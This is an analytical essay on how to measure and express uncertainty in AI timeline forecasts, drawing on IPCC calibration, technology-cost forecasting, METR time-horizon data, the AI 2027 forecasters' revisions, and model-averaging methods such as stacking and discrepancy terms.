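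In its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) allowed for uncertainty that the spread of its models did not capture. Its range for global temperatures ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the models, which contains 90% of the projections, but the IPCC called this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. The chance of an outcome outside the range could therefore be as high as 34% instead of 10%. If the distribution is a bell curve, this is equivalent to a standard deviation up to 1.7 times as large.

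The IPCC based this correction on expert judgement, since nobody can check projections for the end of the century against a long series of earlier ones. It is an out-of-model adjustment like Lifland's, but the IPCC kept the models' range and lowered the probability attached to it, so readers can see both the models' output and the size of the correction.

### A simple model with tested errors

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a fixed model structure on historical technology costs. They collected data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For various past dates, they forecast each technology's later costs using only the previous six years of data. This produced 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead.

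They applied the same model to every technology. It treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so they accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate the constant amount from a few past changes, and any error in that estimate recurs every year. With *m* past changes and a forecast *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

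(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

in units of the technology's estimated year-to-year variance. The *τ* term comes from new shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term from misjudging the trend. The next table uses *m* = 5, as in the main test.

| Years ahead | From new shocks | From misjudging the trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | 160 | 200 |

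The actual squared errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. Intervals based on the formula would therefore have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. Farmer and Lafond corrected this by adding a parameter for how much a good or bad year carries over into the next. Their direct estimate of it from the cost data was 0.25, which was too low. A value of 0.63 reproduced the overall distribution of the errors, and their size at almost every forecast distance from 1 to 20 years.

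The correction can change a single forecast substantially. By 2013, solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. With Farmer and Lafond's solar estimates, the uncorrected formula gives a little over a 1% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, while the corrected formula gives about 5%.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that the structure was probably still wrong. They doubt that one value of the carry-over parameter suits every technology, and the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that the higher value compensates for other faults in the model. The method works anyway because it bases the width of its intervals on the size of past forecast errors. Those include errors from failing to predict abrupt changes in trend, which some technologies in the data underwent and which the model has no term for.

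However, Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole history, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 they dropped include nuclear power, which became more expensive. The calibrated errors therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and probably understate the chance that progress stops. Even among the 53, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

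Adding a second model would not necessarily have helped. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to how many units manufacturers have produced so far, whereas the random walk (a version of Moore's law) uses only time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws' forecast errors on past data. In the vast majority of cases, the errors were in the same direction and of similar size. Both laws usually fail to predict when progress will slow or speed up, so pooling them would widen the intervals only slightly.

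Expert judgement is not a reliable remedy either. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades experts' forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

### What carries over to AI milestones

Nothing suggests that any of these corrections is the right size for AI. Standard deviations should have been about 1.4 times as large for technology costs and up to 1.7 times as large in the IPCC's judgement, while tripling the width of the oil interval was still not enough. Farmer and Lafond could calculate the correction for technology costs because they had thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, whereas the arrival of the first automated coder is a single event that has not happened yet.

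The 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied are also not a good reference class for time horizon. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, while METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months even on its slowest published trend. Among the 53, faster technologies varied more from year to year, so error bars based on slower ones would probably be too narrow.

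Models that agree can share the same error, so their agreement calls for caution even when they have no track record. Ten oil models agreed that the price would stay well above its actual level, six measurements in particle physics agreed with one another, and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws are usually wrong together. The same caution applies to the rough agreement between the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model, because the two share many equations. Physicists could eventually uncover a shared bias with a better instrument. The closest equivalent for timelines is a forecast based on different quantities, such as AI companies' revenue.

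The oil forecasts also show the danger of varying everything except the scenario. Most timeline models assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development and that no major disruption occurs. This assumption plays the same role as the forum's reference scenario, and adding more growth curves does not relax it. Modelers usually state it openly. The forum was open too and warned readers not to treat its reference case as a forecast, but many did anyway.

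The climate comparison supports discounting the raw ranges of timeline models. Climate models rest on well-tested physics, and many institutes build them, yet the IPCC did not take their 90% range at face value. Timeline models have much less theory behind them, so it would be odd to trust their raw ranges more. This applies most clearly to narrow conditional forecasts, such as METR's two-year interval for reaching a one-month horizon, and less to Lifland's published distribution, which already includes a large correction.

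Calibration can still work for quantities that can be observed many times before the milestone arrives. METR keeps adding new AI systems to its series, so researchers can forecast the time horizon six or twelve months ahead, score the forecasts, and use the errors to set the width of later intervals. Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that even a crude growth curve might then give reasonable short-term ranges. But researchers couldn't use those scores to estimate how long a horizon an automated coder needs, so they would still have to rely on judgement for that step.

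## How have timeline forecasts fared against events and against their own revisions?

The milestones in these models still lie ahead, but the dates of a few early percentiles have passed. For example, Lifland's time-horizon method for AI 2027 gave a 10% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before October 2025. It didn't, which is very weak evidence against the forecast. A forecast of 1% would have given that outcome a probability of 99% instead of 90%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

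Timeline forecasts can be tested indirectly in two ways. First, forecasters also predicted things that change before the milestone is reached, such as time horizons and company revenues, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed. Second, forecasters have revised their medians several times, and one can compare the size of each revision with the interval they had stated.

### METR's extrapolation

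Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a one-month (167-hour) time horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (Their introduction puts the late end in 2031, which doesn't affect the comparison here.) The table compares METR's measurements with the horizons at earlier dates on a line that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029. The fourth column moves this line a year earlier to match the early end of the interval, and the fifth continues from o3 at the 143-day doubling time of the 2024 models.

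| System | Released | Long-run trend | Same trend, a year early | 2024 pace from o3 | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.0 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 7.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 8.9 hours | 7.7 hours | 12 hours |
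| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.2 hours | 10.9 hours | 10.3 hours | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were less than a year ahead of the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 12 hours, was 15 months ahead, since the trend does not reach that horizon until May 2027. A year is a generous allowance for error, because the interval is for a date four years after o3. If the error is mainly in the slope, it should be only about half as large for a horizon that the trend reaches two years after o3.

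The last two measurements need some correction. METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 2.3 to 3.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.5's from 4.8 to 5.3. If the new tasks raised Claude Opus 4.6's result by a similar proportion, its horizon on the old tasks would have been between 7.7 and 10.8 hours, which could be inside or outside the generous interval. The Mythos Preview measurement adds little evidence, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and tested an early version of the model. But even METR's lowest alternative estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is twice the horizon given by the long-run trend.

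The interval for the one-month forecast has not begun. If the time horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 207 days, it will reach 167 hours in April 2028, slightly before the interval begins. If it starts at 7.7 hours, it will reach 167 hours in August 2028, just inside the interval. The forecast will therefore probably prove too late unless growth slows to its long-run pace or below. METR would need much longer tasks to test this.

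Kwa and colleagues tested how sensitive their date was to the choice of tasks, the choice of AI systems, noise in the human times and several other sources of error, making 10,000 random changes to the data for each. None of these could produce a change in the trend. They also extrapolated the faster pace of 2024–2025, which gave a one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026. In the table, the faster pace comes much closer to the measurements than the long-run trend. The interval was too narrow because of a structural choice about which years to fit.

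Several systems lie above the line, but they count as roughly one miss because they were all measured on the same tasks. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every system's horizon.

### The pace of AI 2027

AI 2027 made dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and politics. Its forecasters graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

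| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure is 58% to 66% when averaged by category, but the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred averaging by category because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule.

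Some of the grades are also debatable. The forecasters used a SWE-bench Verified score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, whereas *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used 80%, probably from a more generous test setup. The lower score amounts to about a fifth of the predicted gain, and the higher one to more than three fifths. Time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace on the erroneous graph the group had publicised. The low grade for research speed-ups reflects a bad starting point as well as slow progress. One of the forecasters explained on the AI Futures Project's site that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed developers down.

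In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, since the group dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench. It also reported errors that a pace estimate can't capture. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario describes, and AI companies lacked the security that the scenario gives them by mid-2026. By the group's own measure, its largest error was in predicting public attention to AI.

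A pace below 100% does not by itself count against the forecasters' distributions. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of Filan's podcast, Lifland said that the scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing but that his median had moved later by publication. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was then 2028, a year later than in the scenario, though the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Counting from April 2025 to the middle of each year, his median was 39 months away and the scenario's date was 27, which implies a pace of 69%. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and the scenario has it in March 2027, which implies a pace of about 37%. The measured pace of 65% was therefore close to what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than what Lifland expected.

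The group also turns the pace into a date. Its figures imply that the scenario reaches an automated coder about 20 months after publication, so at a pace of *p* the wait is 20/*p* months:

| Pace | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| 58% | February 2028 |
| 65% | late 2027 |
| 75% | mid-2027 |
| 90% | February 2027 |

All these dates fall within about a year, but that range understates the uncertainty. The calculation varies only one number and assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold in the same order, with every stage slowed by the same proportion. When the group allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, the date at a pace of 65% moved from late 2027 to mid-2028, about as far as reducing the pace from 75% to 60% would move it.

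Accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle the date of the milestone either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overshot in 2025 but advises them as a group not to change their views much. It notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still have long timelines because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Events in 2025 could confirm that person's benchmark forecasts without testing their reason for having long timelines.

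The next predictions will be harder to grade because METR's longest task takes 30 hours. In a central run of the April 2025 model, by the end of 2026 AI completes 80% of tasks that take three working weeks, or about 120 hours.

### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table adds the changes since then. The April 2026 dates are approximate because they are the January medians adjusted by the group's stated shift of about 1.5 years. Kokotajlo's August figure comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site.

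| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. Lifland: the AI 2027 model, with a delay for its possible faults |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: cited a discussion with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Lifland: corrections to the model, and METR's trial with developers |
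| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments by judgement |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, more useful coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | slightly earlier | Two new ways of dating the automated coder, and a higher estimate of AI 2027's pace |

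Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and then most of the way back. The two directions had different causes.

In 2025, the forecast dates became later mainly because the model changed. With median settings, the AI 2027 time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The rebuilt model put it in December 2031. The largest part of the five-year gap between the first and last dates arises because the rebuilt model gives early research automation a smaller effect. The AI Futures Project attributed only 0.6 years of the gap to slower-than-expected growth in the 80% time horizon.

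In April 2026, by contrast, the AI Futures Project kept the equations largely the same and changed the inputs. It switched to METR's larger set of tasks, on which the recent trend was faster, and added results for newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

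His date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a rough calculation shows how much each of these changes contributed. If the doubling time stays constant, a value of 4 months instead of 5.5 takes about a year off a four-year wait. Lowering the requirement threefold removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. Together these add up to about the size of the revision, so perhaps a third of it came from a new opinion about the requirement, which METR's measurements do not directly inform.

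Several newspapers made the earlier revision look larger than it was by comparing 2027, the year the group had considered most likely, with the new model's median. For Kokotajlo's AGI forecast, this comparison gives a shift of more than three years, but his median moved by about two and a half. According to the same reader's comment, the two measures moved in opposite directions in August 2026, when Kokotajlo's most likely year went from 2027 to 2028 and his median moved earlier.

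### Were the revisions too large?

A new median inside the old interval does not refute the old forecast, but the old forecast does limit how often large revisions should happen. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, since otherwise they could already predict which way they will change their mind. If today's probability is *p*, the chance that it later rises to *q* or more is therefore at most

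*p*/*q*

When a median moves earlier, the probability of arrival by the new date rises to 50%. The chance of such a revision can be at most twice *p*, the probability the forecaster had previously given to that date. If it were higher, the average of the forecaster's possible later probabilities would exceed *p*. The table's old probabilities for the automated coder are estimates that assume probability rises evenly between the stated percentiles.

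| Revision | Old 10th percentile and median | New median | Old probability of arrival by then | Highest chance of such a revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder, December 2025 to April 2026 | early 2027, late 2029 | mid-2028 | about 30% | about 60% |
| Lifland, automated coder, December 2025 to April 2026 | mid-2027, mid-2032 | mid-2030 | about 34% | about 68% |
| Lifland, transformative AI in 2021, AGI by January 2026 | about 2036, 2060 | 2035 | about 10% | about 20% |

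(For Lifland's December median, the group's April update says early 2032, which would make his revision smaller.)

Neither April revision is evidence that the December intervals were too narrow. Lifland's longer-run change is more striking. In 2021 he gave transformative AI slightly more than a 10% chance by 2036, and by January 2026 he gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2035. At most about one in five such forecasts should change this much, so the change is unusual but far from impossible. The two milestones also differ. He has since said that in 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI because he thought the field attracts those who expect fast progress, so part of the change came from a shift in whom he trusted.

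By contrast, the December 2025 rebuild moved dates later. The new model's median is about five years later than the old time-horizon model's, but well inside the old model's 80% interval of 2025 to 2039. The probability of arrival after the old median rose from 50% to 91%. If forecasters update consistently, the chance of such a rise is at most 55%, so this revision does not prove inconsistent updating either.

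The test is also unfair to a model's raw output. Finding a bug is a legitimate reason to revise a forecast, but a simulation assigns no probability to containing one. Only the forecaster can allow for that, and Lifland did. His own median was 2030 when the two AI 2027 methods gave 2027 and 2028. When the time-horizon model's median later moved by about five years, his own moved by about two, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to mid-2032 for the slightly less demanding automated coder. By April 2026 it was back to mid-2030. His adjusted forecast was therefore closer to his later beliefs than the raw output was, though this doesn't show which was closer to the actual date.

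Lifland's three later revisions in 2025 and early 2026 (the July correction, the early results in November and the finished model) all belong to the same repair work, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence for a trend. New data also may not narrow the range. One of the forecasters told a reader on the AI Futures Project's site that uncertainty should shrink on average but "could easily go up", particularly if progress seems slower. Later dates fall in years when compute and staff grow more slowly, which spreads the remaining probability over more time.

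Judgement affects the revisions as well as the original forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see the same data, yet their April 2026 medians for the automated coder are two years apart, partly because their settings differ. A reply on the AI Futures Project's site attributes the biggest difference outside the model to "vibes": recent progress in coding agents makes an automated coder in 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, while Lifland expects it to take longer.

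In August 2026 the group added two methods that estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one from companies' revenue and the other from how much AI speeds up programmers. Both gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified version before choosing his inputs for programmers' speed-up. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in that update, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

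The same update also makes the forecasts harder to check later. The forecasters had not been clear about whether they were predicting actual dates or dates without any deliberate slowdown, and their assumptions had differed. All of them now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company slows it down and the automated coder arrives late, anyone scoring the forecast will first have to estimate how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

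## How can uncertainty about structure be put into the numbers?

A forecaster who doubts an equation can add competing equations, give it an error term, set aside some probability in case the model is wrong, or adjust the result by judgement. The toy model from the first section shows how each choice changes the dates. In that model, the best AI systems have a time horizon of 1 hour, the milestone is 1,000 hours, and the first doubling takes 4 to 8 months, with all values in that range equally likely. These numbers are invented and are not a forecast.

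| Curve | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 44 months | 60 months | 76 months |
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 39 months | 50 months |
| Plateau at 500 hours | never | never | never |

Ada and Ben, two imaginary forecasters, accept these three curves but weight them differently.

| | Exponential | Superexponential | Plateau | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
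|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 45% | 50% | 5% | 31 months | 48 months | 76 months |
| Ben | 60% | 20% | 20% | 39 months | 60 months | never |

Every superexponential run reaches the milestone by month 52, and these runs contribute 50 percentage points to Ada's forecast. Her 90th percentile requires another 40 points from the exponential curve, whose 45 points are spread evenly between months 40 and 80, so it falls in month 76. Ben never reaches 90% because he puts 20% on the plateau. His median is the same as the exponential curve's because the 20% he puts on earlier dates balances the 20% he puts on "never".

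### One family instead of separate curves

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, would ideally build one larger model that contains the rival models as special cases, instead of weighting them. They note that this can take a lot of thought and computation. The toy model already does this for the exponential (*s* = 0) and the superexponential (*s* = 0.1), where *s* is the share by which each doubling is shorter than the last.

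If *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1, the family's 80% interval runs from 34 to 64 months. A mixture that gives the two separate curves equal weight has an interval of 31 to 72 months. The medians are almost the same, but the family's interval is narrower because most of its draws have moderate acceleration, whereas the mixture contains only the two extremes. The family suits a forecaster who thinks acceleration is a matter of degree, while the mixture suits one who thinks it depends on a yes-or-no question, such as whether very long tasks require new skills.

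Adding a ceiling lets the model include a plateau, as well as some intermediate cases in which the milestone is delayed but still reached. For example, with a first doubling time of 6 months and no acceleration, a ceiling of 1,100 hours delays the milestone from 60 months to about 80.

Choosing a range for the ceiling is difficult. Suppose it lies between 100 hours and 1 million hours, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The ceiling then has a 25% chance of being below 1,000 hours, in which case the milestone never arrives. Raising the top of the range to 100 million hours lowers that chance to 17%, and raising it to a trillion hours lowers it to 10%. The forecaster has replaced a guess about the weight on the plateau with a guess about the highest possible ceiling, which is no easier to make and is harder for readers to notice.

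### Weights from the data

Bayesian model averaging keeps the curves separate and updates their weights with data. If P(*k*) is the weight on model *k* beforehand, the new weight is

P(*k* | data) = P(data | *k*) × P(*k*) / Σⱼ P(data | *j*) × P(*j*)

P(data | *k*) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values that model *k* allows. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery (1995) recommend converting Bayes factors into weights when the aim is prediction. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues argue in *Bayesian model averaging* that analysts who instead pick one model and treat it as the truth become overconfident and take more risk than they realise.

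With time-horizon data, though, the update achieves very little. Suppose twelve earlier systems, released at regular intervals, took the horizon from 2 minutes to 1 hour, which is five doublings. After fitting the exponential and superexponential curves to that period, each with its own starting horizon and doubling time, Ben finds that they typically differ by only 0.11 doublings, or 8%. If the measurements have independent, bell-shaped errors, the logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of the true curve is on average about

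*n* × *d*² / (2σ²)

where *n* is the number of systems, *d* the typical difference between the curves, and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If σ is one doubling, twelve systems give a Bayes factor of 1.08. When the exponential is the true curve, Ben's weights of 60%, 20% and 20% become 61%, 19% and 20%. Halving σ raises the factor only to about 1.4.

Raftery (1996), in *Approximate Bayes factors*, considers a Bayes factor below 3 barely worth mentioning and calls the evidence strong at 20 or more. With σ at one doubling, Ben would need about 460 systems from the same period to reach 20. Real systems would provide even less evidence, because their errors are not independent.

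The weight on the plateau hardly changes. At a horizon of 1 hour, a curve with a ceiling of 500 hours is 0.2% below the exponential, so the Bayes factor between them is almost exactly 1. The weight stays at about 5% for Ada and 20% for Ben, even though it determines whether the 90th percentile has a date.

The prior ranges set for the models' parameters can affect the models' weights more than the data do. Yao and colleagues give an example in which the data put a parameter between −1 and 1, and its prior is normal with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 has practically no effect on the fit but cuts the model's marginal likelihood about tenfold. A forecaster who set a needlessly wide prior on a parameter of one curve could therefore reduce that curve's weight far more than data on twelve systems would.

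Listing nearly identical models separately can also distort the weights. If Ben gives equal weight to each of three curves, then adds a second, nearly identical exponential and keeps the weights equal, the probability of exponential growth rises from a third to half without any new evidence. Listing both the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model could have a similar effect.

### Weights from past forecasts

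Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the pooled forecast most accurate. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, these are the weights that maximise

Σᵢ log(Σₖ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ))

where *p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that model *k* gave to outcome *y*ᵢ without having seen it. The weights must be positive or zero and add up to 1.

Yao and colleagues get such probabilities by leaving out each data point in turn and predicting it from the others. For a growth curve, this mostly tests how well the curve predicts systems that fall between known ones. A timeline forecaster needs to know how well the curve extrapolates, and testing that means fitting it only to early systems and forecasting later ones.

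Suppose Ada has forecast the horizon a year ahead ten times with each model. Seven times, the exponential gave the actual outcome a probability of 60% and the superexponential gave it 30%. The other three times, the exponential gave it 20% and the superexponential gave it 50%. Stacking then gives the exponential a weight of 87%, and Bayesian averaging that starts from equal weights gives it 89%.

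The two methods diverge as the record grows. After 100 forecasts in the same proportions, stacking still gives the exponential 87% of the weight, while Bayesian averaging gives the superexponential less than one part in a billion. Bayesian averaging rests on the assumption that one of the listed models is true, so its weight concentrates on a single model as data accumulate. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, the data came from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the candidates were bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. With enough data, Bayesian averaging put all its weight on 3, while stacking kept a combination of candidates that predicted better. Repeating a model in the list also does not affect the stacked forecast.

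A short record makes the stacking weights unstable. The exponential did better on seven of Ada's ten occasions, but its weight would be 60% if it had done better on six and 100% if it had done better on eight. Yao and colleagues found that their shortcut for leaving out data points was unreliable with fewer than five data points per parameter, so a dozen systems would be enough for only two parameters.

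Even a long record might not help Ada choose a weight for the plateau. Until growth slows, the exponential and the plateau make nearly the same forecasts, so any split of the weight between them gives nearly the same score. Stacking can show which curves forecast well a year ahead, but Ada would still have to guess the probability of "never".

### An error term for the model

The methods so far compare several models. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, start with one model and estimate how far it is from reality. Their equation for an observation *z* under conditions *x* is

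*z* = η(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + ε

Here η is the model's prediction with parameters θ, and ε is measurement error. The discrepancy δ is the gap between the model and reality even with the best parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and estimate it together with θ.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows why the term δ matters, using the example of a machine that would do 0.65 units of work per unit of effort if there were no friction. Friction takes a growing share as effort increases, but the model is a straight line that omits it. O'Hagan fitted the line, without δ, to 91 observations at efforts between 2 and 6. The estimated efficiency was 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, which puts it 17 standard deviations below the true value. Adding observations reduced the standard deviation but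 did not correct the estimate.

Including δ made the estimate of the efficiency much less certain, though it still missed the true value. Predictions within the range of the data were good and improved with more observations. The method failed far outside that range because the data contain no information about the discrepancy there. O'Hagan warns that even the wide intervals the method gives for such predictions may be too narrow.

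To apply this to the exponential in the toy model, let δ be a random walk that starts at zero and has a standard deviation of one doubling after a year. The 80% interval widens from 44–76 to about 40–85 months. The size of the random steps is an assumption. The walk still leaves out the plateau, because it moves the horizon up and down around a line that keeps rising, so the horizon eventually passes 1,000 hours.

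O'Hagan got better results by adding what he knew about friction, which is zero without effort and increases with it. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) likewise recovered the true parameter values only when they described the discrepancy realistically. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) suggests fitting several kinds of output at once, which makes it easier to tell a wrong parameter from a wrong model. A timeline modeller could fit time horizon, revenue and programmers' speed-up together. That might reveal errors in how the model links them today, but it would not show how the discrepancy behaves at horizons of years.

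### Room for something else

Suppose growth stalls for three years and then resumes, turning a 60-month wait into a 96-month one. All three curves give 96 months zero probability, so any weighted average of them does too. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, makes the general point that a weighted average of models cannot reproduce a process that works differently from all of them.

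One remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these", as Cotra did with 10%. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) call this the Probability of a Big Surprise, meaning an important event that the model cannot simulate. Such a surprise has zero probability in "model-land", their imaginary world where a model's assumptions hold exactly.

The reserve also needs dates. If Ada holds back 5% and scales her other weights down to match, her percentiles depend on where that 5% falls:

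| Ada's reserve of 5% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before the other dates | 29 months | 47 months | 75 months |
| All on "never" | 31 months | 48 months | 80 months |

The median barely changes. Putting a 10% reserve on "never" would leave her without a 90th percentile, because the plateau already has some weight. She could avoid a false choice by publishing the reserve separately, without dates, but readers who need a probability for a particular year would then have to divide it up themselves.

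Experts can also use judgement to correct the finished distribution. Thompson and Smith recommend repeated testing for weather-like tasks, in which forecasters can check the same model against many outcomes, and expert judgement about the model's limits for climate-like tasks, in which they cannot. They cite the IPCC's lower confidence in its climate models' range as an example of such judgement.

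If Ada followed the IPCC, she would keep her interval of 31 to 76 months but call it, say, a 60% interval instead of an 80% one. Readers would not know where the other 40% of the probability lies. If she moved the percentiles, as Lifland does, she would give readers a complete distribution, but they could not tell why she had changed each date unless she listed the reasons separately.

### Separate teams

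Forecasters can also compare models from teams that work independently. One team may overlook a curve that another finds obvious, and the differences between the teams' forecast dates give a rough measure of how much structural choices matter.

But a few teams may not be enough. If each team has a 20% chance of choosing the plateau, the chance that none of three independent teams chooses it is 51%. With ten teams, that chance falls to 11%. If the teams all copy one another, it stays at 80% however many there are. Timeline modellers could work more independently by agreeing on a milestone and a set of data, then keeping their equations private until everyone has finished.

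Thompson and Smith doubt that pooling would produce real probabilities even then. A forecaster can put a distribution on a parameter because it is a number, but a model's structure is a function, and nobody knows how to put a relevant distribution on all possible functions. They see no clear reason why the combined forecast of several imperfect models should resemble the forecast of a perfect one. This is a good argument against treating the share of teams that predict an early date as the probability of that date. The spread between teams can still show that a single team's interval is too narrow.

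### Testing one structural choice

Before averaging anything, a modeller can alter one assumption and see whether the answer changes. The health economist Froolow did this with a model by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps that must all happen. Carlsmith's model contains no dates, so it cannot represent a case in which people solve AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend) after dangerous AI arrives but in time to prevent a disaster.

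Froolow changed the model so that a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment and an unrelated catastrophe each take an uncertain time, and whichever comes first prevents the others. He drew the times from his 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk and ran the model thousands of times. He kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages so that they could not cause any change in the result. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

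The survey's median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. If a model uses only the medians, alignment always comes a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment first, and when Froolow sampled individual answers, alignment sometimes did come first. Structural and parameter uncertainty depended on each other here, because the spread of dates had no effect until the structure allowed the events to happen in either order.

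The result supports Froolow's method of changing one assumption while holding the numbers fixed, which also made the size of the effect easy to check. It does not show that AI timelines are too early, too late or too narrow, because the model's output was a probability of catastrophe. The dates were survey answers that he used as inputs, and the model assumed that AI would arrive before 2070. The one-third reduction also does not indicate how much a typical structural change matters, since he looked for an assumption that experts had already questioned. Froolow did not consider his model better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. It treats alignment as a single event that depends only on time, which may also be wrong.

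### Are the weights worth having?

The weights are guesses that the data cannot settle, and in the toy example they move the median by a year and determine whether the 90th percentile exists. But a forecaster who publishes a single curve is also guessing, because this gives that curve a weight of 100%. Thompson and Smith similarly argue that taking any model's output at face value implicitly treats its structure as perfect. Ada can at least publish her results under Ben's weights too. Readers would then see that both forecasters give the milestone a substantial chance of arriving within five years (Ada 72%, Ben 50%) and that they disagree mostly about the plateau.

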